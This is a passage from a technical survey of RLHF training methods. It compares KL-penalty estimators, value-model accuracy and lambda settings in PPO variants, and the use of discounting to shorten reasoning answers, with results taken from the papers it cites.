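| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | reversed divergence at each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1, and at 0.05 it performed about the same as it did without a penalty. The paper lists the Qwen run at 0.1 as both stable and unstable. Since the K1 term's gradient is zero on average, Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the noise it adds, which grows with $\beta$.

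Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at $\beta$ = 0.05, it gave 6.21% higher accuracy than K3 in the loss on two sets of mathematics problems, and 19.06% higher accuracy on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative gains, so 19% would raise an accuracy of 50% to just under 60%. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%), although Shah and colleagues stress the larger gain outside mathematics. The results support K1 in the reward on both kinds of task, but they don't establish which kind generally benefits more.

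A smaller experiment is better evidence that the bias in the gradient matters. Shah and colleagues put K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct in either case. After 150 steps at $\beta$ = 0.1, both versions beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone was best in mathematics, and K3 in both places was best in the sciences, so K3 did no harm once its gradient was complete.

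Shah and colleagues could not explain why the correct gradient produced better models. During training, K3 in the loss kept the reversed divergence lower, and K1 in the reward led to lower entropy, but they did not see how either difference would raise accuracy.

Part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty, because the same $\beta$ does not restrain the policy equally in both places. In the two-token example, the gradient is 0.300 with K3 in the loss and 0.222 with the penalty in the reward. For a policy of 0.99 and 0.01, the gradients are 0.49 and 0.045. Training tends to make a policy more confident, and K3 in the loss restrains a confident policy much more strongly on average. Lower coefficients gave higher accuracy with both combinations, and in a further test on predicting the behaviour of code, no penalty worked best. K3 in the loss might therefore have done better with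 a $\beta$ below 0.05, which Shah and colleagues did not try in these comparisons. This explanation would also fit Tang and Munos's result, which showed no difference between runs compared at equal divergence. Comparing the two combinations at equal divergence on the same evaluation tasks would help settle this.

The ranking also held in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses come from a policy several updates behind. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with $\beta$ = 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty, but the other two combinations did not. K1 in the reward again gave better final results on every evaluation task for the MATH model. None of the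 four gradients is exactly correct in this setting, so the theory does not predict the result.

### Correcting for old samples

Ordinary PPO also uses samples from an older policy, starting with the second gradient step on each batch. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 estimates the KL divergence only on tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities it uses. On other tokens, it is still non-negative, but its average is not the KL divergence.

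The remedy is to weight each sample by PPO's ratio, $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Zhang and colleagues showed that GRPO's penalty lacks this weight and proposed $\rho\,\text{K3}$ instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, makes the same correction and reports that it helps training converge stably.

The weight matters even on the first gradient step, when $\rho$ is exactly 1. Its value is 1 but its derivative is not zero, so differentiating the product gives both terms of the gradient:

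$$\nabla(\rho\,\text{K3}) = \rho\,\big(\text{K3} + 1 - e^{-k}\big)\nabla\log\pi = \rho\,k\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The exponentials cancel, leaving only the log-ratio. In the two-token example, the gradient goes from 0.300 back to 0.222. K3's smaller variance is also lost, because at each token this update matches the one from K2 in the loss, apart from the weight.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* says that uncorrected K3 behaves worst on tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference model does. In the earlier example, the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the reference model gives each 0.5, the rare token has a log-ratio of −3.9. In GRPO's original loss, drawing it adds 49$\beta$ to its advantage, compared with 3.9$\beta$ after the correction. The policy draws this token only 1% of the time, but those draws supply about 99% of the average pull toward the reference model.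 Most batches with few visits to this prefix would therefore contain almost none of that pull, and an occasional batch would contain a very large one.

For tokens that the policy has made more likely, K3 in the loss never lowers the advantage by more than $\beta$. If a token is 100 times as likely as under the reference model, K3 lowers its advantage by 0.99$\beta$, while the log-ratio lowers it by 4.6$\beta$. This limit may be one reason why K3 in the loss is usually stable, since most sampled tokens are ones that the policy has made more likely.

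Zhang and colleagues' full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, on problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Their method also clips the ratios differently and periodically updates the reference model, so the gain doesn't show how much the missing weight matters.

A per-token weight adjusts for the choice of that token, but not for the prefix, which also came from the old policy, or for the effect on later tokens. A full correction would multiply the ratios over the whole response, but Shah and colleagues note that this product becomes very noisy for long responses.

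### The squared log-ratio

Some researchers use K2 in the loss instead of K3 because K2's gradient there is correct for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid called k3+, which has K3's value and K2's derivative. Training depends only on the derivative, so k3+ trains the model as K2 would, and K3 affects only the logged value. The paper adds that K2's gradient also becomes biased on old samples, though generally less than K3's.

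K3 causes more trouble when applied to a whole response at once, because the exponential then contains the sum of all the log-ratios. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and has to estimate probabilities for whole responses. It compares the three estimates on Sudoku puzzles and uses K2 because that gave stable training.

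Squaring can also combine the score and the penalty in one loss. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, start from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of KL control and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} + \log Z(x)\Big)^2$$

When the samples come from the policy itself, the loss's average gradient equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is minimized by the same policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective. When the samples come from any other source, the loss is still lowest at $\pi = \pi^*$ if they cover every response $\pi^*$ can give. K2 used as a separate penalty alongside PPO's clipped term has no such guarantee.

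The constant $\log Z$ is unknown, but averaging over several responses to the same prompt gives an estimate. Fawkes and Hartford trace a version of this loss to Moonshot's Kimi models, whose training loss measures drift from the sampling policy and uses the average score in place of the constant. They also extend the loss to a family of divergences that includes the reversed KL divergence. In asynchronous language-model training, the divergences that favour covering more of the target distribution produced more varied policies.

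### Summing over the vocabulary

All three estimates use only the token the policy sampled. A program can instead sum over the vocabulary to get the exact divergence at each position, and average only over the sampled prefixes. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and never has more variance than K1. It is also never negative. The method is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known.

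Differentiating the exact divergence $D_t$ at position $t$ is safe as far as token $t$ is concerned, because the sum already covers every token the policy might choose. The prefix is still a sample, so the gradient needs a sampling term for it:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\nabla D_t + D_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{<t}\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A program that simply adds $D_t$ to its loss would drop the second part and miss the effect of earlier tokens on later penalties, as with K2.

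Amini and colleagues measured the estimates on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the overall estimate was 0.16 for K1, 0.11 for the exact sums and 2.54 for K3. K3's average was 6.28, a discrepancy they attribute to numerical instability. K3 was noisier than K1, the opposite of Schulman's result with normal distributions, because of a few negative reviews that the original model would often write and the trained one almost never does. These make $e^{-k}$ very large.

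Amini and colleagues applied K3 to whole reviews, whereas GRPO applies it to single tokens, where the ratios are smaller. But K3 can vary more than K1 even at a single token. For the policy with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, its standard deviation is about ten times that of K1.

They then trained models with RLOO, using either the log-ratio or the exact sums for the penalty's gradient. Across five runs per method, scores and divergences varied less with the exact sums. They also trained 18 models per method with coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both score and divergence, 76% used the exact sums, as did 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. Both methods have the correct average gradient, so this gain comes from less noise. The evidence is limited to one small model and one task. The exact sums also require both models' full distributions at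 every position, while the log-ratio requires only one probability from each.

### What normalised advantages do to β

K3 in the loss is stable in most published runs, close to the correct gradient while the policy stays near the reference model, and easy to combine with GRPO's advantages. But as with whitened advantages, rescaling the score without the penalty changes the effective $\beta$. According to the derivation in *DeepSeekMath*, each token's gradient has the coefficient

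$$\frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{s} + \beta\big(e^{-k_t} - 1\big)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Multiplying through by $s$ shows the balance in terms of the original scores:

$$R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R) + \beta s\,\big(e^{-k_t} - 1\big)$$

The effective coefficient is therefore $\beta s$, which differs from prompt to prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04 and samples 64 responses per question. For scores of 1 and 0, the effective coefficient is:

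| Correct responses out of 64 | Standard deviation $s$ | Effective coefficient $\beta s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 6 or 58 | 0.29 | 0.012 |
| 1 or 63 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0 or 64 | 0 | only the penalty acts |

As the policy masters a question, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the score. Once the group contains no wrong answers, the advantages are all zero, and the penalty alone pulls the policy back towards the reference model. With a learned reward model, $s$ also depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier group of four responses, $s$ was 0.38, giving an effective coefficient of 0.015.

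RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the coefficients in Shah and colleagues' experiments apply directly to the scores. A $\beta$ of 0.05 in their runs therefore made the KL penalty at least 2.5 times as strong, relative to the reward for a correct answer, as *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 would with the same scoring.

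## 2024 to 2026: value models and λ on long responses

RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model, but PPO needs one to distinguish good tokens from bad ones. A direct way to check whether the value model is accurate enough for this is to sample many continuations of a partial response and compare their average score with the model's estimate.

### Checking predictions against sampled continuations

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used such continuations to measure the errors of PPO's value model and to replace it. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a prefix is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from it. To measure the errors, they sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03.

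On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter policy's value model was within 0.05 of the sampled value no more than about 65% of the time. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the model memorises early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalises poorly to later ones, which vary more.

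Yet the value models' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which usually counts as good, so a value model can have high explained variance and still predict individual steps poorly.

VinePPO drops the value model. It samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step and averages their scores. Every token in a reasoning step gets the same advantage, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, each training step took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps and 1.5 times less time. With the smaller model, it needed a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. Accuracy rose when VinePPO used three continuations instead of one, and rose again with nine.

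Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better value estimates, but the two methods also use the values differently. Their PPO runs used $\lambda$ = 1, the best setting they found between 0.95 and 1, while VinePPO uses the change in value over a single step. Suppose a step leaves the probability of success at 0.5, so its true advantage is zero. At $\lambda$ = 1, even a perfect value model gives it an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the solution succeeds. VinePPO's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24. So VinePPO would keep part of its lead even if PPO's value model made no errors.

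### Wrong levels and wrong changes

At $\lambda$ = 1, the value model is only a baseline, so predictions that are too high or too low add noise to the policy gradient but no bias. Below 1, the advantage depends on how the predictions change from token to token. Suppose a mistake lowers the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.2, and the response ends 200 tokens later with a wrong answer, but the value model predicts 0.5 throughout. At $\lambda$ = 1, the mistaken token has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. At $\lambda$ = 0.95, the only non-zero one-step error is the −0.5 at the end, and its weight in the mistaken token's advantage is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. If the value model wrongly raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 at the mistake, the advantage there becomes about +0.1, and training makes the mistake more likely.

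A prediction that is too low at every token also causes a wrong change when it jumps to the real score at the end. This jump does more harm in long responses.

### A value model that starts too low

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, where solutions can run to thousands of tokens. They started with two common RLHF choices, setting $\lambda$ = 0.95 and initializing the value model from a reward model. The responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell, even though the program that checked the responses scored only the final answer.

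A reward model learns to score finished text and tends to give lower outputs for unfinished text. Hugging Face's summary ending in "leave me alone?" illustrates what happens when those outputs serve as value predictions:

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after, or score | One-step error | Advantage, $\lambda$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | −3.93 | 0.70 | 4.91 |
| alone | −3.93 | −1.83 | 2.10 | 4.44 |
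| ? | −1.83 | 0.24 | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| end of text | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Every one-step error is positive, and the errors accumulate backwards, so earlier tokens get larger advantages whether or not they were good choices. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in long responses and concluded that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter responses.

In the GAE formula, a low prediction before a token raises the advantage of every choice equally, but low predictions after it reduce the advantage of continuing when $\lambda$ < 1. Suppose the policy can either end its response or write 100 more tokens, with an average score of 0.5 in both cases, and the value model predicts −0.5 for every unfinished response. Ending has an advantage of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. If the policy continues, the same error of 1.0 occurs 100 tokens later, and at $\lambda$ = 0.95 its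 weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Ending therefore appears better by almost a full point, though the two choices are equally good. At $\lambda$ = 1, both have an advantage of 1.0.

The decay also slows the correction of the value model's predictions. When the same $\lambda$ sets the model's targets, the target for a prefix 100 tokens from the end contains only 0.6% of the score. The rest of the target comes from the model's earlier predictions, so accurate values take many updates to spread back from the end of the response.

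Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, which together they call value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO):

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the value model on the actual returns.
2. During reinforcement learning, they use $\lambda$ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower value, 0.95 by default, for the policy's advantages.

They argue that noisy targets harm the fitting of a value model less than noisy advantages harm a policy update. They also offer a proof that any value function can be used in the policy's advantages without adding bias. However, the proof cancels only the prediction made before the token. The later predictions stay in the formula and cause bias when they are wrong.

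The table gives accuracy on problems from the AIME competition with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 comes from a run with twice the token limit, where VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. At equal token limits, VC-PPO scored 41.9 and PPO 5.6.

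Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping $\lambda$ = 1 for the value targets. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The result at 1 matches that of VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$, both here and on a set of science questions, so the run without separate values probably used $\lambda$ = 1 for both the policy and the value targets. If so, the 12-point drop measures the benefit of reducing noise in the policy's advantages and does not measure the harm from decayed value targets.

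Ahmadian et al. and Kazemnejad et al. had both found $\lambda$ = 1 best. Pretraining the value model may explain the difference. A value model that already fits the starting policy can track changes in the policy well enough that a slightly lower $\lambda$ reduces noise more than it adds bias. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was higher with 100 pretraining steps (30.1%) than with 50 (20.6%) or 150 (25.1%).

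### A λ that depends on length

A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 reaches about 20 tokens ahead, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Another ByteDance paper, by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *VAPO*, keeps both remedies and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With their setting of $\alpha$ = 0.05, the reach $1/(1-\lambda)$ is always 5% of the response:

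| Response length | $\lambda$ | Reach in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

Yue and colleagues motivate the formula with the weight of 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens. But under their own setting, the score's weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, regardless of response length, so early tokens still get their credit almost entirely from the value model. Short responses also get a lower $\lambda$ than before.

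The ablations fit this reading. Starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without separate values of $\lambda$, and 45 without the length-dependent formula. VAPO also includes four changes that don't concern the value model, such as looser clipping for tokens that become more likely. Removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

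*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with $\alpha$ = 0.4, so the score still has a weight of about 8% at the first token. The paper tests each part of its method on 1,460 mathematics problems that its 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should therefore bring the training reward close to 100%, and a failure to do so points to a fault in the optimisation.

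Ordinary PPO failed this test even at $\lambda$ = 1. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues replaced PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again because the value model, which estimates the probability of success, was predicting numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. At $\lambda$ = 1 these errors had only added noise, but at 0.99 they entered the advantages as false changes in value. Forcing the predictions into the valid range made training stable again.

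Training the value model on final scores, as in VC-PPO, helped further. With $\lambda$ = 0.99, the value model's targets had contained its own predictions, so its explained variance rose close to 1 even while the policy's training was still unstable. On about 40,000 problems, the complete method, which sampled one response per prompt, beat a group baseline that sampled 16. Both used the same total number of responses.

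### Predicting the direction of change

In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a value model's predictions move in the right direction. At five points during training, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter policy. They then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine positions in every response, spaced at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of its length. Finally, they compared the sign of the predicted change between neighbouring positions with the sign of the change estimated from the continuations.

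The standard value model was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the probability of success by 0.99, while the value model predicted a rise of 0.04. Neighbouring positions in the test are a tenth of a response apart, so it measures credit for whole passages and doesn't show how well the model does on single tokens.

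TPPO's remedy starts from Bayes' rule. Each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed, and its effect is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of $V/(1-V)$:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

Suppose a prefix has an even chance of success, and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. If the token after that is half as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds fall to 1.5 and the probability to 0.6. The log-odds change by +1.10 at the first token and −0.69 at the second.

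An ordinary value model predicts each prefix's value separately. TPPO's model outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability with a sigmoid. Training compares every probability with the final outcome using binary cross-entropy. The individual numbers have no targets of their own, so training adjusts each one using the combined errors of all the predictions it affects. Bayes' rule describes the true values, so it does not guarantee that the learned numbers match the real evidence in each token.

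The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. VAPO, which had raised ordinary PPO's score from 5 to 60 in ByteDance's experiments, did worse than PPO on the smaller model and no better on the larger one. But PPO already used $\lambda$ = 1 here, so it did not have the decay that VAPO corrects. Wang and colleagues also say their VAPO runs used the length-dependent $\lambda$, looser clipping and an extra loss on correct answers, but they don't mention value pretraining, which mattered most in VAPO's own ablations.

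TPPO outperformed PPO, but the reason is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained value models for a fixed policy with the same loss, the cumulative design raised directional accuracy only from 50.7% to 52.7%. The main experiments also used $\lambda$ = 1, where errors in the predicted changes add noise but do not misdirect credit on average, so the gain there must come from a less noisy baseline or steadier optimisation. TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position tested on AIME responses. Giving PPO's value model TPPO's loss without the cumulative sum closed part of the gap. TPPO also stayed ahead when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.95 or 0, where predicted changes matter more.

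TPPO's advantages also matched the signs of reference advantages, computed from sampled values, more often than PPO's did, by 15 to 20 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks. With scores of 0 and 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes every advantage positive in a correct response and negative in a wrong one. Such a prediction can disagree with the reference only where all 128 continuations got the same score as the original response, because the reference advantage is then exactly zero. PPO's policy seems to have produced more prefixes of this kind. At the last checkpoint, the sampled value did not change over 51% of the intervals in its responses, compared with 32% for TPPO. That 19-point difference almost equals the 19.4-point gain in agreement, and the two figures are within two points of each other at all the other checkpoints.

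### Value models that reason first

A larger value model does not seem to solve the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fitted standard value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Shan and colleagues also adopted VC-PPO's pretraining and undecayed targets, but found them insufficient.

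They suggest that one pass through a network is too little computation to judge a partial solution. Their value model writes out its reasoning and then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average score, because a value depends on which policy will finish the solution. GPT-5 made a poor value model when it lacked such information. The reasoning value model was more accurate and improved with size, and the policy trained with it kept improving after the others had levelled off. Because every value estimate requires generating text, the method assigns credit to segments of a response instead of single tokens.

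### One value for the whole response

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the earlier Wang and Li, drew the opposite conclusion in *SPPO*. They plotted value predictions along correct and incorrect solutions, and found that the predictions for the two separated only near the end. They therefore train the value model to predict success from the prompt alone. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, $R(x,y) - V(x)$, as in RLOO, but the baseline is learned, so it needs only one response per prompt.

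The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, $\lambda$ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model | – | 58.56 |

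SPPO's lead over GRPO is small, but it reached GRPO's best result 5.9 times faster because it generates fewer responses per prompt. The small value model's success suggests that judging a problem's difficulty takes less capacity than solving it.

Even this simpler prediction was only roughly accurate, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual success rates on 200 prompts. The model predicted a success rate of about 0.5 for problems that the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. SPPO can tolerate such errors because it uses no later predictions, so an error in the baseline adds only noise.

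Once the answer is settled, the remaining tokens deserve little credit, so PPO's advantages should be small near the end of correct solutions, although the SPPO paper also treats this as a fault. The problem is that the value model doesn't recognise good and bad steps earlier on. PPO at $\lambda$ = 1 and SPPO have the same average gradient before clipping, so SPPO's improvement over PPO must come from lower noise and better stability, as TPPO's does at $\lambda$ = 1.

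In Wang and colleagues' *TPPO* paper, SPPO scored 35.6 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.0 on the 8-billion-parameter one, beating PPO by 1.0 and 0.5 points but trailing TPPO by 6.0 and 7.9. Using one value per prompt can match a poor token-level value model with fewer computing resources, but using a better token-level model produced higher scores on these tasks.

### When the value must also predict penalties

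The experiments in this section scored responses by checking their answers, and most used little or no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, as did the TPPO and SPPO papers. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 0.0001 and put the penalty in the loss. The value models in these experiments therefore had to predict only the final score. With the penalty in the reward, the value also includes the expected future penalties, which changes several of these results.

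First, with a KL penalty in the reward, the value is no longer a probability. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, with 20 nats of divergence still to come and $\beta$ = 0.05. The value is 0.30 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.70. TPPO's log-odds and SPPO's loss cannot represent that number, and the bounds that Qi and colleagues impose would exclude it. One solution is to predict the score and the penalties separately. Because GAE is linear in rewards and predictions, each part could have its own advantage, even with a different $\lambda$, and the two could then be summed.

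The correct direction of change can also differ. A token that raises the probability of success by 0.02 but leads to one more nat of later divergence lowers the value by 0.03. Sampled continuations could still supply reference values, but the reference model would also have to process every continuation.

Pretraining the value model also helps less. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, all the log-ratios are zero, so a value model fitted at that point learns nothing about KL penalties. Nonzero penalties appear only as the policy moves away from the reference, and the value model has to learn to predict them during the run.

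Finally, $\lambda$ changes the balance between score and penalty when the value model is poor. Suppose the value model predicts the same number everywhere, and the penalties are equal at every token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the score but about 20% of the penalties from that point on, because many of them are close by. The penalty is then about 33 times as strong relative to the score as $\beta$ implies. At $\lambda = 1$, the balance matches $\beta$ however poor the value model is.

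## 2019 to 2026: discounting, per-token penalties and the length of answers

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 can weaken the score relative to the penalty, but only if the value model is poor. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 has this effect even with a perfect value model, and it also changes which responses are best. Few developers try it, and according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, values below 1 remain largely unexplored as a way to control length.

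The usual justification for $\gamma = 1$ is that every response stops at the end token or the length limit, so the undiscounted sum of rewards is finite, whereas it can be infinite in a task that never ends. In RLHF, the KL penalty provides a second reason. The KL divergence over whole responses gives every log-ratio a weight of 1. With a discount, the first token's return instead contains $k_1 + \gamma k_2 + \gamma^2 k_3 + \cdots$, whose average is no longer the divergence. A departure from the reference model late in a response is then penalized less than the same departure early on.

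### What a discount does to the returns

With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the four-token response has these returns:

| Token | Reward | Return, $\gamma$ = 1 | Return, $\gamma$ = 0.9 | Part from the score | Part from the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.609 | 0.729 | −0.120 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.732 | 0.810 | −0.078 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.791 | 0.900 | −0.109 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 1.000 | −0.010 |

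Without discounting, the penalties lower token 1's return by 0.14, so the discount removes a little of the penalty for later drift. It removes a larger share of the score, which is added only at the last token. In a 1,000-token response with equal penalties and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the first token's return includes about 10% of the penalties but only 0.004% of the score.

The effect on length depends on the sign of the score. Suppose a 100-token response and a 200-token response both score 1.0. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, and ignoring the penalty, their first tokens have returns of 0.37 and 0.14, so training favours the shorter response. If both score −1.0, the returns are −0.37 and −0.14, and training favours the longer one. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but subtracting 2 from every score could reverse the preference, although it would change nothing at $\gamma$ = 1.

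Changing $\lambda$ does not change the objective. Suppose the value model is exact and a policy chooses with equal probability between two tokens, where one leads to a correct answer in 10 tokens and the other in 50. At $\gamma$ = 1, both tokens have an expected advantage of zero for any $\lambda$. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, their returns are 0.91 and 0.61, so their advantages are 0.15 and −0.15. More sampling would not remove this difference, because the shorter answer is better under the discounted objective.

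When the value model is wrong, $\lambda$ can also affect length, as ByteDance's shrinking responses showed. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that with $\lambda$ below 1, PPO lengthens responses with negative scores and shortens those with positive ones. Its proof concerns the size of the average loss, which doesn't by itself determine how the policy changes. A more direct reason is that the error at the end of a response mostly affects the last few tokens, including the end token. A score lower than the value model predicted makes the end token less likely, so the policy keeps writing.

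Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response scored −0.5, and the responses grew longer. A value model that predicted −0.5 everywhere would have made every advantage zero, so the growth probably depended on prediction errors. They still prefer $\lambda$ to $\gamma$ for encouraging short correct answers. Discounting makes the one-step error $\gamma V - V$ instead of zero when the predicted value stays at $V$ from one token to the next.

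### Discounting correct answers

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used the preference for short answers deliberately. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so there are no negative scores to reward delay. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $L$ is the average length of the correct ones, the discounted objective for $\gamma$ close to 1 is approximately

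$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a $\gamma$ below 1 for which the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. How close to 1 $\gamma$ must be depends on the policies being compared. For example, a policy that is right 80% of the time in 200 tokens beats one that is right 75% of the time in 100 tokens only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9994.

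In their experiments, they multiplied the correctness score by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and trained with GRPO, so all tokens in a response shared one discounted score. When they also discounted the final answer and formatting, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They added a KL penalty towards a reference model, which they periodically replaced with the current policy, to keep the policy from suddenly learning to stop early.

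| Test | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |

On GSM8K, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen and 13% shorter for Llama. On four harder problem sets, answers became 14–22% shorter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 33–43% shorter for Microsoft's Phi-4. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on one of these sets, AMC 2023, but it has only 40 problems.

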